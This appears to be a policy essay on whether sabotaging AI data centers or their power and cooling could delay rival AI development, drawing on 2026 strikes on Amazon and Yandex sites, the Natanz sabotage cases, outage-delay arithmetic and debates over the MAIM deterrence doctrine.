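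A large training run can easily meet the first condition, because a checkpoint can be copied to another continent. The second is much harder to meet, because the run needs tens of thousands of linked chips and other users already occupy most large clusters. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. A developer with only one campus would have nowhere to load the checkpoint, while a developer with several could move the run to another campus but would have to stop whatever was running there.

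### Three strikes on Yandex in four days

Ukraine's drone campaign came closer to hitting AI training computers than the Gulf strikes did. On October 8, drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The whole site stopped operating. It holds two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI models, and the company could not say whether they were damaged, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. A second strike the next day disabled several modules of a data center in Kaluga, and a third strike shut down a data center in Vladimir on the night of October 10 to 11.

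| Site | First strike | Reported damage | State of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | March 1 | Two buildings hit, fire, water | One zone beyond recovery in September, disruption still open in mid-November |
| Amazon, Bahrain | March 2 | Damage from a nearby strike, then further attacks | Whole region unavailable, next update due in early 2027 |
| Yandex, Sasovo | October 8 | Fire | Closed, no reopening date by October 11 |
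| Yandex, Kaluga | October 9 | Several modules disabled | Partly closed, no reopening date by October 11 |
| Yandex, Vladimir | October 11 | Damage to the site's infrastructure | Closed on October 11 |

The Yandex reports come from the first days after the strikes, so they give only minimum durations for the outages, but they show how a company loses its spare capacity over repeated strikes. After the first strike, Yandex said its main consumer services were working normally, although outside customers such as Russian Railways had problems. After the third, more than 80 cloud services were failing, along with the voice assistant and the music service. Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reports that Yandex called its remaining setup "unstable" and told customers to use any other recovery plan they had.

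These sites are small compared with a gigawatt AI campus. The Vladimir data center draws 40 to 50 MW, about a twentieth as much. Replacing the machines could still be difficult, because the Sasovo supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips and sanctions restrict Russia's chip imports. Yandex's rival Sberbank calls those imports the main bottleneck for Russian AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. An attack that cut only the electricity would have left the chips usable.

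### Hitting the building or its electricity

Yandex's cloud division at first reported "power-supply problems" in one zone after the Sasovo strike, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Amazon's first notices used almost the same words. It would be wrong to count either company's notices as evidence of an attack on electricity supplies.

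The Vladimir strike damaged both the data center and the local electricity supply, which allows a rough comparison of their recovery times. Two substations shut down and about 5,000 residents lost power, according to UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia*. By Sunday morning, hours after the strike, utility crews had restored about 80 percent of the electricity in the affected areas, the regional governor said in The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. The same day, Yandex reported that the data center had completely suspended operations. The reports do not establish whether the data center depended on those substations.

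The first premise therefore looks weak for an attacker with long-range drones. A data center is a large building that is easy to find, and the attacker doesn't need to know how it gets its power. Hitting the building also makes its batteries and generators largely irrelevant, because they cannot supply a hall whose wiring has burned.

A drone strike can't pass for an accident. Iran and Ukraine were already at war with their targets or with their targets' allies, so neither strike shows whether an attacker could bear the consequences in peacetime. The Russian case does suggest that a state with big AI campuses of its own would have to expect retaliation in kind. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described his country's actions as a "mirror-like" response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, some of which had suspended operations.

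It is also unclear whether the Sasovo drones were meant for the supercomputers. The data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry, and The Kyiv Independent reports that either could have been the target.

### Dispersal, burial and air defense

Before the war, the UAE planned a 5 GW AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site. In September, Reuters, citing six people familiar with the plan, reported that officials were quietly revising it (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and additional backup power and cooling. The changes were not final.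 G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

Most of these measures protect the chips better than they protect the electricity.

Dispersing data centers limits the damage one strike can do. If the 5 GW were spread over ten equal sites, closing one would remove a tenth of the computing. But each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting a cluster can slow a training run, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out. If a run needed all ten sites at once, losing any one would interrupt it. The sites could also come to depend on the same power plant. State-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically to supply data centers, and an attack on it could affect every site that relied on it.

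Burying a data hall protects it from drones and, if it is deep enough, from many missiles. Burial does not protect the power lines that lead to the hall, and Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz has lost power. A buried cluster also has to get rid of as much heat as one on the surface, so a gigawatt site would still need pipes and large cooling equipment in the open air, where an attacker could hit it. Burial may therefore turn the first premise from false to true, because power and cooling would become easier targets than the chips, much as they do in *AI 2027*.

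Air defense covers an area, so it can protect a campus's substation, chillers and any adjacent power plant as well as the data halls. Power plants, transmission lines and pipelines farther away need their own defenses. Air defense also doesn't stop every drone or missile, and Iran has fired more than 2,800 of them at the UAE. Russia said it shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir strike, but the data center was still hit.

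Only one item on the Emirati list, additional backup power and cooling, directly addresses a loss of outside supply. It would help a campus through an outage of hours or days. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) mentions another option, keeping spare parts on hand, which would shorten an outage whether the attacker had damaged the building's own equipment or the substation that feeds it.

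Some companies are trying to keep the locations of their data centers secret. An Oracle executive told The National (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026) that the company is reluctant to reveal where its new Gulf sites are. Yandex has blurred its data centers on its own maps. Secrecy might work for a small cloud site, but a gigawatt campus is visible in satellite images. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of the first phase of the Emirati campus.

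Oracle also offers a "digital embassy", which lets a customer move its cloud to another country while keeping legal control. This would save a bank's records but would not replace a lost training cluster.

### The unsigned OpenAI lease

OpenAI was to be the first tenant of the Emirati campus and eventually take a fifth of its capacity, or 1 GW. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September, and the newspaper described the deal as apparently stalled. None of the people it cited gave the attacks as the reason. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE. In early November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

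If the war keeps tenants away, Iran will have prevented far more computing in the Gulf than it destroyed. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, compares the data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." So far, most companies have stayed. EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, and that the first 200 MW of the Emirati campus were due in the last quarter of 2026. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030. But several international developers have told Tahir Gok, a consultant who follows the Gulf market, that their boards have become more cautious about further commitments.

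## Three attacks on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant

Attackers have damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz through both its control systems and its electricity supply, which makes it the nearest precedent for attacking an AI campus by either route. The sabotage threatened under MAIM is closer to these attacks than to the nuclear standoff between the superpowers that MAIM is named after.

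An enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, the kind that fuel reactors and bombs, separate from the heavier ones. It has to slow down in stages, so a sudden loss of power can make it vibrate until it breaks.

Engineers pipe the centrifuges together in groups called cascades, which at Natanz usually hold 164 to 174 machines each. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a bomb normally requires enrichment to about 90 percent.

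The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) describes Natanz as heavily guarded, with two large halls more than 50 feet underground, anti-aircraft guns, and its own power grid with emergency backup. The computers that control the centrifuges have no internet connection. Attackers have still damaged the plant at least three times.

| | Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | April 2021 | June 2025 |
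|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Malicious software in the plant's controls | Explosion that cut main and backup power | Air strikes on power equipment and halls |
| Centrifuges lost | About 1,000 | Probably about 3,000 | Unknown, out of more than 18,400 underground |
| Delay | Disputed, from very little to two years | Under five months at the plant | Disputed, from a few months to two years for the whole program |
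| Who did it | United States and Israel, according to unnamed participants | Israel, according to unnamed officials | Israel, openly |
| Iran's response | Replaced the machines and added more | Enrichment to 60 percent within a week | Missiles, and an end to cooperation with inspectors |

### Stuxnet

Planning began in 2006 under President George W. Bush, according to the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012, reprinted in D'Ascanio, 2015). Participants told the newspaper that American and Israeli programmers mapped the plant's controls, then tested their software on centrifuges Libya had given up. The first attacks came in 2008. Two of the world's most capable states thus needed about two years to prepare, and they still depended on people to get the software into the plant. The Intercept reports that a mole working for Dutch intelligence carried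 in the first version and that outside engineers unknowingly brought in later ones.

The software made centrifuges speed up or slow down until some broke, while operators in the control room saw normal readings. Outsiders discovered it in the summer of 2010, after it had spread around the world by mistake.

The best evidence of the damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Albright, Brannan and Walrond used its reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) and found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. The Times dates the loss of nearly 1,000 machines to the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet was discovered, but the inspectors' counts fit the earlier date better.

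These centrifuges often broke even without an attack. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his coauthors that as many as 10 percent could fail in a normal year, which would be about 870 of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. If Stuxnet was the cause, it broke roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as could normally fail in a year.

The American government estimated internally that the software had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, the journalist David Sanger says in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012). He adds that some outside experts disagreed. Their case is strong, because the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly during the months when the machines seem to have broken. Albright and his coauthors later found that the attack helped slow the program but did not stop the stockpile from growing, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled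 Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank.

*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, a 2013 article by Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London, calls the claim that Stuxnet stalled the program "easily refuted". Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that she thinks the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

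An estimate of a two-year delay is defensible only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, and Sanger concedes that nobody can know whether it would have. Some evidence supports a smaller delay. In August 2010, six cascades in the damaged part of the plant were still idle, and Iran was using more gas per kilogram of enriched uranium than before.

Some of the delay came from confusion. Sanger says the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges offline while they tried to find out what was wrong. This part of the Stuxnet story applies well to AI, since engineers might also lose more time looking for the cause of an unexplained fault in a training run than they lost to the fault itself.

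Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The United States had not acknowledged the attack when the Times published its account.

### The explosion of April 2021

On April 11, 2021, an explosion cut off the main and emergency power to the underground halls. Israeli media first reported a cyberattack. Two intelligence officials then told the New York Times that a large explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system, according to ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called ‘Nuclear Terrorism’* (2021). American and Israeli sources told reporters that Israel was responsible, though Israel did not formally say so.

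Nobody has made public how the attackers prepared. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought the attack likely involved an infiltrator or some other physical element, because the power system had its own protection and several backups. If he is right, this case gives the first premise little support, because the supply was on the same guarded site as the centrifuges and reaching it probably required someone on the inside.

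David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued at the time that the centrifuges were the real target. He told The Intercept that power is easy to restore, even after damage to electrical equipment, so a blackout alone would have achieved little. But if the backup failed together with the main supply, the centrifuges would stop so abruptly that some would break.

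The next IAEA inspection report supported his account. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) infers that the explosion destroyed 15 cascades of Iran's oldest centrifuge model and three of a newer one, about half of those installed. Output fell by more than half. According to an IAEA count quoted by the Crisis Group, Iran had 5,060 of the older machines in 30 cascades before the explosion, and each cascade of the newer model held 174. The explosion therefore probably destroyed about 3,000 machines.

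Researchers quoted in JNS's *Natanz blast likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline, though its progression is troublesome* gave a higher figure of 5,000, which is close to the total number of older machines. All of them may have stopped at first, but about half were evidently running again within weeks. The exact number destroyed is unknown because Iran had stopped giving the IAEA data from its monitoring equipment that February.

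Iran rebuilt in less than five months. News reports had predicted a delay of nine months, and Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, had thought Iran could rebuild in six if it had the parts. By August 25, Iran was feeding gas into 29 of its 30 older cascades, and its overall enrichment capacity was a quarter higher than in late May, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021). It recovered this quickly because it had enough spare centrifuges, some of which it had put into storage under the 2015 nuclear deal.

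The institute also estimated how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Its worst case in May was 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the explosion. The institute describes the difference as a month, but the difference between its figures is about 17 days. By September the worst case had fallen to one month, less than the 1.75 months estimated for May without the explosion.

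### Enrichment to 60 percent

The time fell partly because Iran had begun to enrich uranium above 20 percent for the first time. On April 13, two days after the explosion, it announced that it would enrich to 60 percent and add 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to The Iran Primer. Production began on April 17 in a smaller pilot plant at Natanz. By early November Iran had 17.7 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, compared with the roughly 40 kilograms that would be enough for a bomb.

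Iran presented its enrichment to 60 percent as its answer to the sabotage, but it probably had other reasons too. Talks to revive the nuclear deal had just begun in Vienna, and the new material gave Iranian negotiators something to trade. The sabotage may also have given Iran an occasion to do something it was already considering, since its plans seem to have been ready. According to an IAEA inspection report (2021), a technical document that Iran updated on April 13, two days after the sabotage, already described three ways of reaching 60 percent, which is more engineering than Iran is likely to have done in that time.

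Iran was slower to carry out other parts of its response. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports a notice, dated April 17, that Iran would install four more cascades of an advanced centrifuge model at the damaged plant. Iran had not started installing them by November, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021).

### The strikes of June 2025

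On June 13, 2025, Israel bombed Natanz at the start of a 12-day war. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) reports that the strikes destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant, where Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent, along with the site's substation, main power building, emergency power supply and backup generators. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* counts more than 18,400 centrifuges installed in the underground halls. Israel must have prepared for a long time, but the IAEA's statements describe only the damage.

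On June 16, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the underground hall showed no sign of a physical attack, but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there, according to an IAEA statement. In the BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* (2025), he said the power cut had probably left the centrifuges "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether."

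It is hard to tell how many centrifuges broke because the power failed and how many because a bomb hit them. Grossi had inferred the damage from how centrifuges behave when they lose power, without an inspection of the underground halls. For a few days, the attack looked like the clearest case anywhere of bombs disabling buried machines by cutting off their electricity. Later that week, the IAEA found signs in satellite images that the strikes had also hit the halls directly.

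The delay is just as hard to assign to one cause. The United States bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites on June 22, and the published estimates cover the whole campaign. In a leaked preliminary assessment, US military intelligence estimated the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in early July that it was closer to two years. Israel had also struck two sites where Iran made centrifuge parts, so Iran could not count on stock and new production to recover as it had in 2021.

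Israel openly acknowledged its role. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and in July it suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

### Why a blackout does less harm to chips

Centrifuges can break when the power fails, while AI chips usually switch off undamaged and restart when power and cooling return. A blackout of a few minutes can therefore ruin many centrifuges but would barely delay a training run with a recent checkpoint. An attacker can cause a long delay at a centrifuge plant by briefly cutting every source of power, but at an AI campus he has to keep the power off for as long as he wants the delay to last.

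The loss of electricity explains only part of the delay at Natanz after the 2021 explosion, because power returned to much of the plant within about six weeks. Iran's nuclear chief said the day after the explosion that parts of the plant were running on emergency power, and Heinonen thought a destroyed transformer or generator would take only a few weeks to replace. In late May, about six weeks after the explosion, Iran was feeding gas into 20 cascades, compared with 35 to 37 before it, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran Nuclear Watchdog Report Suggests Impact of Suspected Israeli Sabotage*. Most of the remaining delay came from replacing broken centrifuges, and an AI cluster that had only lost power would need no comparable repairs.

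Restoring electricity might take longer at a large campus than at Natanz, though. Centrifuges use far less power than a gigawatt of chips, so Natanz's transformers are smaller and easier to replace.

If an attack did destroy the chips, an AI developer would probably be worse off than Iran was in 2021. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, some of them an outdated model it had little other use for. No AI developer is known to keep a spare cluster in storage, and new chips are scarce. But to destroy the chips, an attacker would normally have to hit the building or get into its systems.

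### One plant or several campuses

Iran had declared enrichment plants at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow, which is inside a mountain. A leading AI developer today may use half a dozen campuses or more, some of them rented, so losing one would remove a smaller share of its capacity than losing Natanz would for Iran. The fictional Chinese zone in *AI 2027*, which holds most of China's AI chips behind closed networks, is much more like Natanz than any American developer's campuses are.

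Even with so few plants, Iran kept its most sensitive work going in 2021. Fordow and the pilot plant produced uranium enriched to 20 percent at a steady rate through the summer while the main halls recovered, and the pilot plant also produced the 60 percent uranium. A developer with several campuses could likewise continue its most important training run at an undamaged site, unless the run needed more linked chips than any of those sites had.

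The 2021 explosion slowed Iran's production of enriched uranium, but Iran still had the uranium it had already enriched. Similarly, an AI developer keeps its checkpoints after an outage.

Israel does not seem to have suffered much direct retaliation for the 2021 explosion. The Intercept mentions cyberattacks on Israel's water supply after earlier sabotage at Natanz in July 2020. It reports that Iran also vowed revenge for the 2021 explosion, but that it was unclear what form this would take. However, Iran was under sanctions and much weaker than Israel and its American ally. A state with AI campuses worth attacking could do far more damage in return.

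## How much AI development an outage would delay

AI chips usually survive a power cut, unlike Iran's centrifuges. The delay to a developer therefore depends mostly on how long the outage lasts, how much of the developer's computing it stops, and whether other campuses can take over the work.

### One training run

A sudden stop can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it costs half the interval between them, on top of the outage and the restart:

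expected delay = outage + restart time + checkpoint interval ÷ 2

Meta recorded such stops in unusual detail in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. The training run for the largest model, on 16,384 Nvidia chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 came about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so Meta lost at most 130 hours, or about 17 minutes per stop.

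Clusters have grown a lot since then. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a cluster of 300,000 chips, roughly the number a 1 GW campus can power, would have a fault every ten minutes. Its operator would have to save checkpoints very often or swap out failed machines while the rest kept working. Developers therefore have strong reasons to prepare for sudden stops even without a threat of sabotage.

A blackout is harder to recover from than one failed chip because every machine stops at once, the cooling has to be running before the chips can restart, and some equipment may not restart at all. The table compares a well-prepared operator with a badly prepared one, using invented restart times.

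| Outage | Delay with hourly checkpoints and a 2-hour restart | Delay with daily checkpoints and a 24-hour restart |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.75 hours | 36.25 hours |
| 6 hours | 8.5 hours | 42 hours |
| 5 days | 5.1 days | 6.5 days |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months and 1.5 days |

Preparation matters most in short outages, which are also the ones that batteries can cover. Even a few minutes of battery power may give the operator time to save a final checkpoint. The longest outage in Ukraine in 2015 lasted six hours, and one of that length would add about 0.4 percent to a 90-day run at the well-prepared campus. Checkpoints make almost no difference in an outage that lasts months.

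### A developer with several campuses

If one of a developer's campuses goes dark, the loss is

computing lost = the campus's share of capacity × length of the outage

If a campus with 25 percent of a developer's computing capacity is off for half a year, the developer loses 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one eighth, of a year's computing. If its capacity otherwise stays constant and it can move work freely between campuses, the developer needs an extra month and a half to catch up. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would have to keep that campus off for two years to cause a six-month delay.

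Growth in the developer's computing capacity shortens the delay. Suppose capacity doubles every year and a milestone was due a year after the outage began. By then the developer would have twice as much capacity, so it would make up the lost computing in about three weeks. Even if the campus never reopened, no milestone would be delayed by more than about seven weeks, as long as the rest of the growth continued as planned.

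The developer can also choose which work to give up. A 2026 model of attacks on AI computing assumes that the leading company uses 37 percent of its most advanced computing to serve customers. Such a company could lose 25 percent of its capacity and keep all its research going if it cut the computing for customers by about two thirds. That would be expensive, and few companies could do it for long without government help.

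These calculations treat all computing as interchangeable. If the developer has only one cluster big enough for its most important run, the same six-month outage could delay that run by six months instead of six weeks. Even then, the developer may be able to continue the run on a slower cluster. If the model fits on a cluster half as fast, a run with three months left would take six months and finish three months late.

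### Training across sites

A developer can also spread one training run over several campuses. In the simplest arrangement, each site processes different data, and after every step the sites combine the changes they have calculated for the model. The amount of data they exchange causes more delay than the distance between them. Light crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about five milliseconds, but for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a site has to send about 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. If the sites did this after every step, they could spend much of their time waiting. Developers can lay more fibre. They can also let each site take many steps before combining results, though this may make the training less efficient.

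If a training run is split across four equal sites and one loses power, the run stops until engineers remove that site from it, then continues at three quarters of its former speed. A run with three months of work left would then take four months, even if the site stayed off for a year. Splitting the run also makes interruptions more frequent, because a fault at any of the four sites affects it.

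### What a model of destroyed chips found

The 2026 model, whose author Delaney mentored, estimates how far strikes on computing would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It starts from the amount of computing needed to train an AI model at a given milestone. It then uses forecasts of chip production and data on existing clusters to estimate how much computing each country has over time and how it is distributed across sites. In the model, China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strikes. The model also estimates how quickly software improves, because better methods need fewer chips and researchers need computing to find them. Finally, it removes the computing that an attack would destroy and compares when the country reaches the milestone with and without the attack.

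Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's computing in a single attack would delay AI development very little. Each year adds more computing than the last, so new chips soon make up for the destroyed ones.

Destroying the factories of the main Taiwanese and Chinese chipmakers causes a peak delay almost ten times as long as attacking existing clusters, because most of the computing in the forecast does not exist yet. Such an attack works best early, when there is the least evidence to justify it. By the time very powerful models appear, the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking clusters as well as factories adds little to the peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer. The longest delays come when the attacker also keeps destroying 90 percent of the new computing every month. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay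 of three years or less.

The victim can recover much of the loss by pooling its remaining computing power. In the model, the government takes nine tenths of it and gives it to the leading company for research, which nearly offsets the combined attack on clusters and factories. If the attacker hits only the chip supply, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. Pooling chips would resemble Iran's response to the 2021 explosion, which was to enrich uranium further.

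The model assumes that the victim keeps building at full speed, whatever the cost. Investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centers during a bombing campaign, which would lengthen the delays unless the government paid. The results also depend on a forecast of automated AI research that nobody can test yet. But the conclusion that a long delay would require attacks on several dozen sites, rather than one campus, is fairly robust.

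### When the chips survive but have no power

After an outage, the developer does not have to buy new chips, so a single outage should usually cause less delay than destroying the same chips. In the model, even destroying 90 percent of the chips once causes little delay. This counts against the third premise, that the stop lasts long enough to matter.

A long loss of power or cooling at a site is an important exception, because recovery in the model comes from new chips, which need both. If an attack destroys only the chips, the owner can replace them with newer, faster ones. But if the campus loses its grid connection for two years, it can't power the old chips or new ones. The owner could move the chips to another site, but only one with spare power and cooling. Since developers already wait years for grid connections, a lost connection could be harder to replace than the chips it served.

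An outage that long would require an attack on equipment that is slow to replace, at a campus with no spare equipment and no other supply. A government could also redirect electricity to the most important campus, much as it could pool computing.

### What MAIM says about power and cooling

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base MAIM on the expectation that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals and might even undermine their nuclear deterrents. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, since both work by preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay a destabilizing project for some years, until states can monitor one another's AI development and enforce limits on it.

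Electricity and cooling have only a small part in MAIM, as targets on one middle step of its escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, so conventional weapons can reach them. Being able to attack the building directly makes an attack on its electricity or cooling less necessary. They also point to weak security at AI companies and to fragile chip supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years. MAIM could therefore work even if attacks on the electricity supply did not.

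Critics doubt that the threat would make anyone stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an argument by Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. A threat to the power supply is an even weaker deterrent, because an outage that delays a developer by three weeks sets it back far less than giving up would.

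Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the race continues, because the threatened state has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest kinds of research if those would provoke an attack. The argument about money is weak for electricity, since a spare transformer costs little compared with a gigawatt campus. The argument about risky research is better, but only if the attacker can cause a delay that the developer fears.

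### Objections to MAIM

Nuclear deterrence assumes that the victim knows whom to retaliate against. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM does not work like mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear doctrine it is named after. One difference, he and Delaney say, is that it may be unclear who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing who would do it.

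That is a fair answer for deterrence by expected loss, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous power cut is a poor signal because the victim may well think it was an accident. The attacker could explain the attack privately, as Chinese officials reportedly came close to doing in Geneva, but would then lose much of its deniability.

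*Retaliation.* Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that MAIM offers the reliable retaliation on which MAD depends. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need it, since a state would sabotage a project because it is dangerous, not in response to an attack. This answers the comparison with MAD, but leaves open what the victim would do to the saboteur. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that cyberattacks may not be enough, and that strikes on data centers would pit China and the United States, both nuclear powers, against each other.

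Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that a bid for superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right in the long run, but for now the victim decides how to respond, and a government that does not believe it is threatening anyone will see sabotage only as an attack on its territory.

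One objection to attacking power supplies is that it kills people who have nothing to do with AI, as the shooting in Moore County did. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly. The closest thing to an answer is the original MAIM proposal's advice to build data centers in remote places. That helps less with an attack on the supply than with a missile strike, because a remote campus may still share a substation, a pipeline or a water utility with nearby towns.

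A threat works better if the other side knows what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Delaney writes that a developer could enlarge its clusters and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth starting a war over.

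Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly specific red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise, since states can keep talking, leave some ambiguity on purpose, and clarify their limits through small escalations. Delaney similarly points out that no rule specifies exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

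How much a short outage matters depends on how quickly a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Stopping the main cluster for five days would hardly matter if the decisive period lasted two years, but it would be a serious setback if the period lasted two weeks, provided the developer had no other cluster and the attacker already had access. A faster recursion also leaves a saboteur less time to notice that the line has been crossed, though ambiguity about where the line lies can still deter.

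### Delaney's probabilities

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he sees about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he sees about a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war.

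0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He therefore estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first two figures alone give a 42 percent chance of a six-month delay, whether or not the United States then backs down.

These are one analyst's judgments, and they cover every means of attack on his list, up to nuclear weapons. The chance that attacks on electricity and cooling would be enough must be lower. If it were 20 percent instead of 60 at the second step, the total would fall to about 8 percent. Even large one-time strikes on computing had little effect in the 2026 model, which is a reason to lower that step's probability. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could stop progress at all. Delaney's 60 percent is easier to defend if China keeps attacking, or if fear of something worse makes the United States slow down before its computing runs short.

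### Whether cutting the power is less escalatory

An attack on the electricity supply seems the milder option. It can stop a cluster without killing the people who work there, and an attacker who has only opened breakers can offer to stop doing so as part of a deal, whereas burned chips cannot be given back. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, but that a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project would break with established practice.

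Data centers share the grid with the public, so attacking it can be more dangerous than striking one remote building. A government whose hospitals have lost power may not know that the target was a training run, and will not care much if it does. American officials think China hacked US utilities to prepare for a war over Taiwan, so a sudden outage could look like the start of that war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can work. As an example, they write that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems eager to find out where the limit is. If this threat is what has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it should also discourage them from attacking it to stop a training run.

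How escalatory an attack is depends largely on whether the attacker can confine the outage to the campus. Stopping an islanded power plant or a campus's own chillers is probably less escalatory than bombing the data halls, while blacking out a region is probably more so. Opening a few breakers causes the least anger but also the shortest delay. A six-month delay would normally require lasting damage at many campuses, and the victim would be unlikely to see that as a limited act, even if the attacker targeted only transformers and not chips.

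A quieter way to slow a rival is to keep its new campuses from getting power. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a foreign state could use propaganda to inflame local anger at data centers and at the electricity and water projects they need. If a campus with a quarter of a developer's capacity opened a year late as a result, the developer would lose a quarter of a year's computing, twice the loss from the six-month outage above. The local opposition would often be genuine, so the foreign state's role would be hard to prove and even harder to retaliate against.
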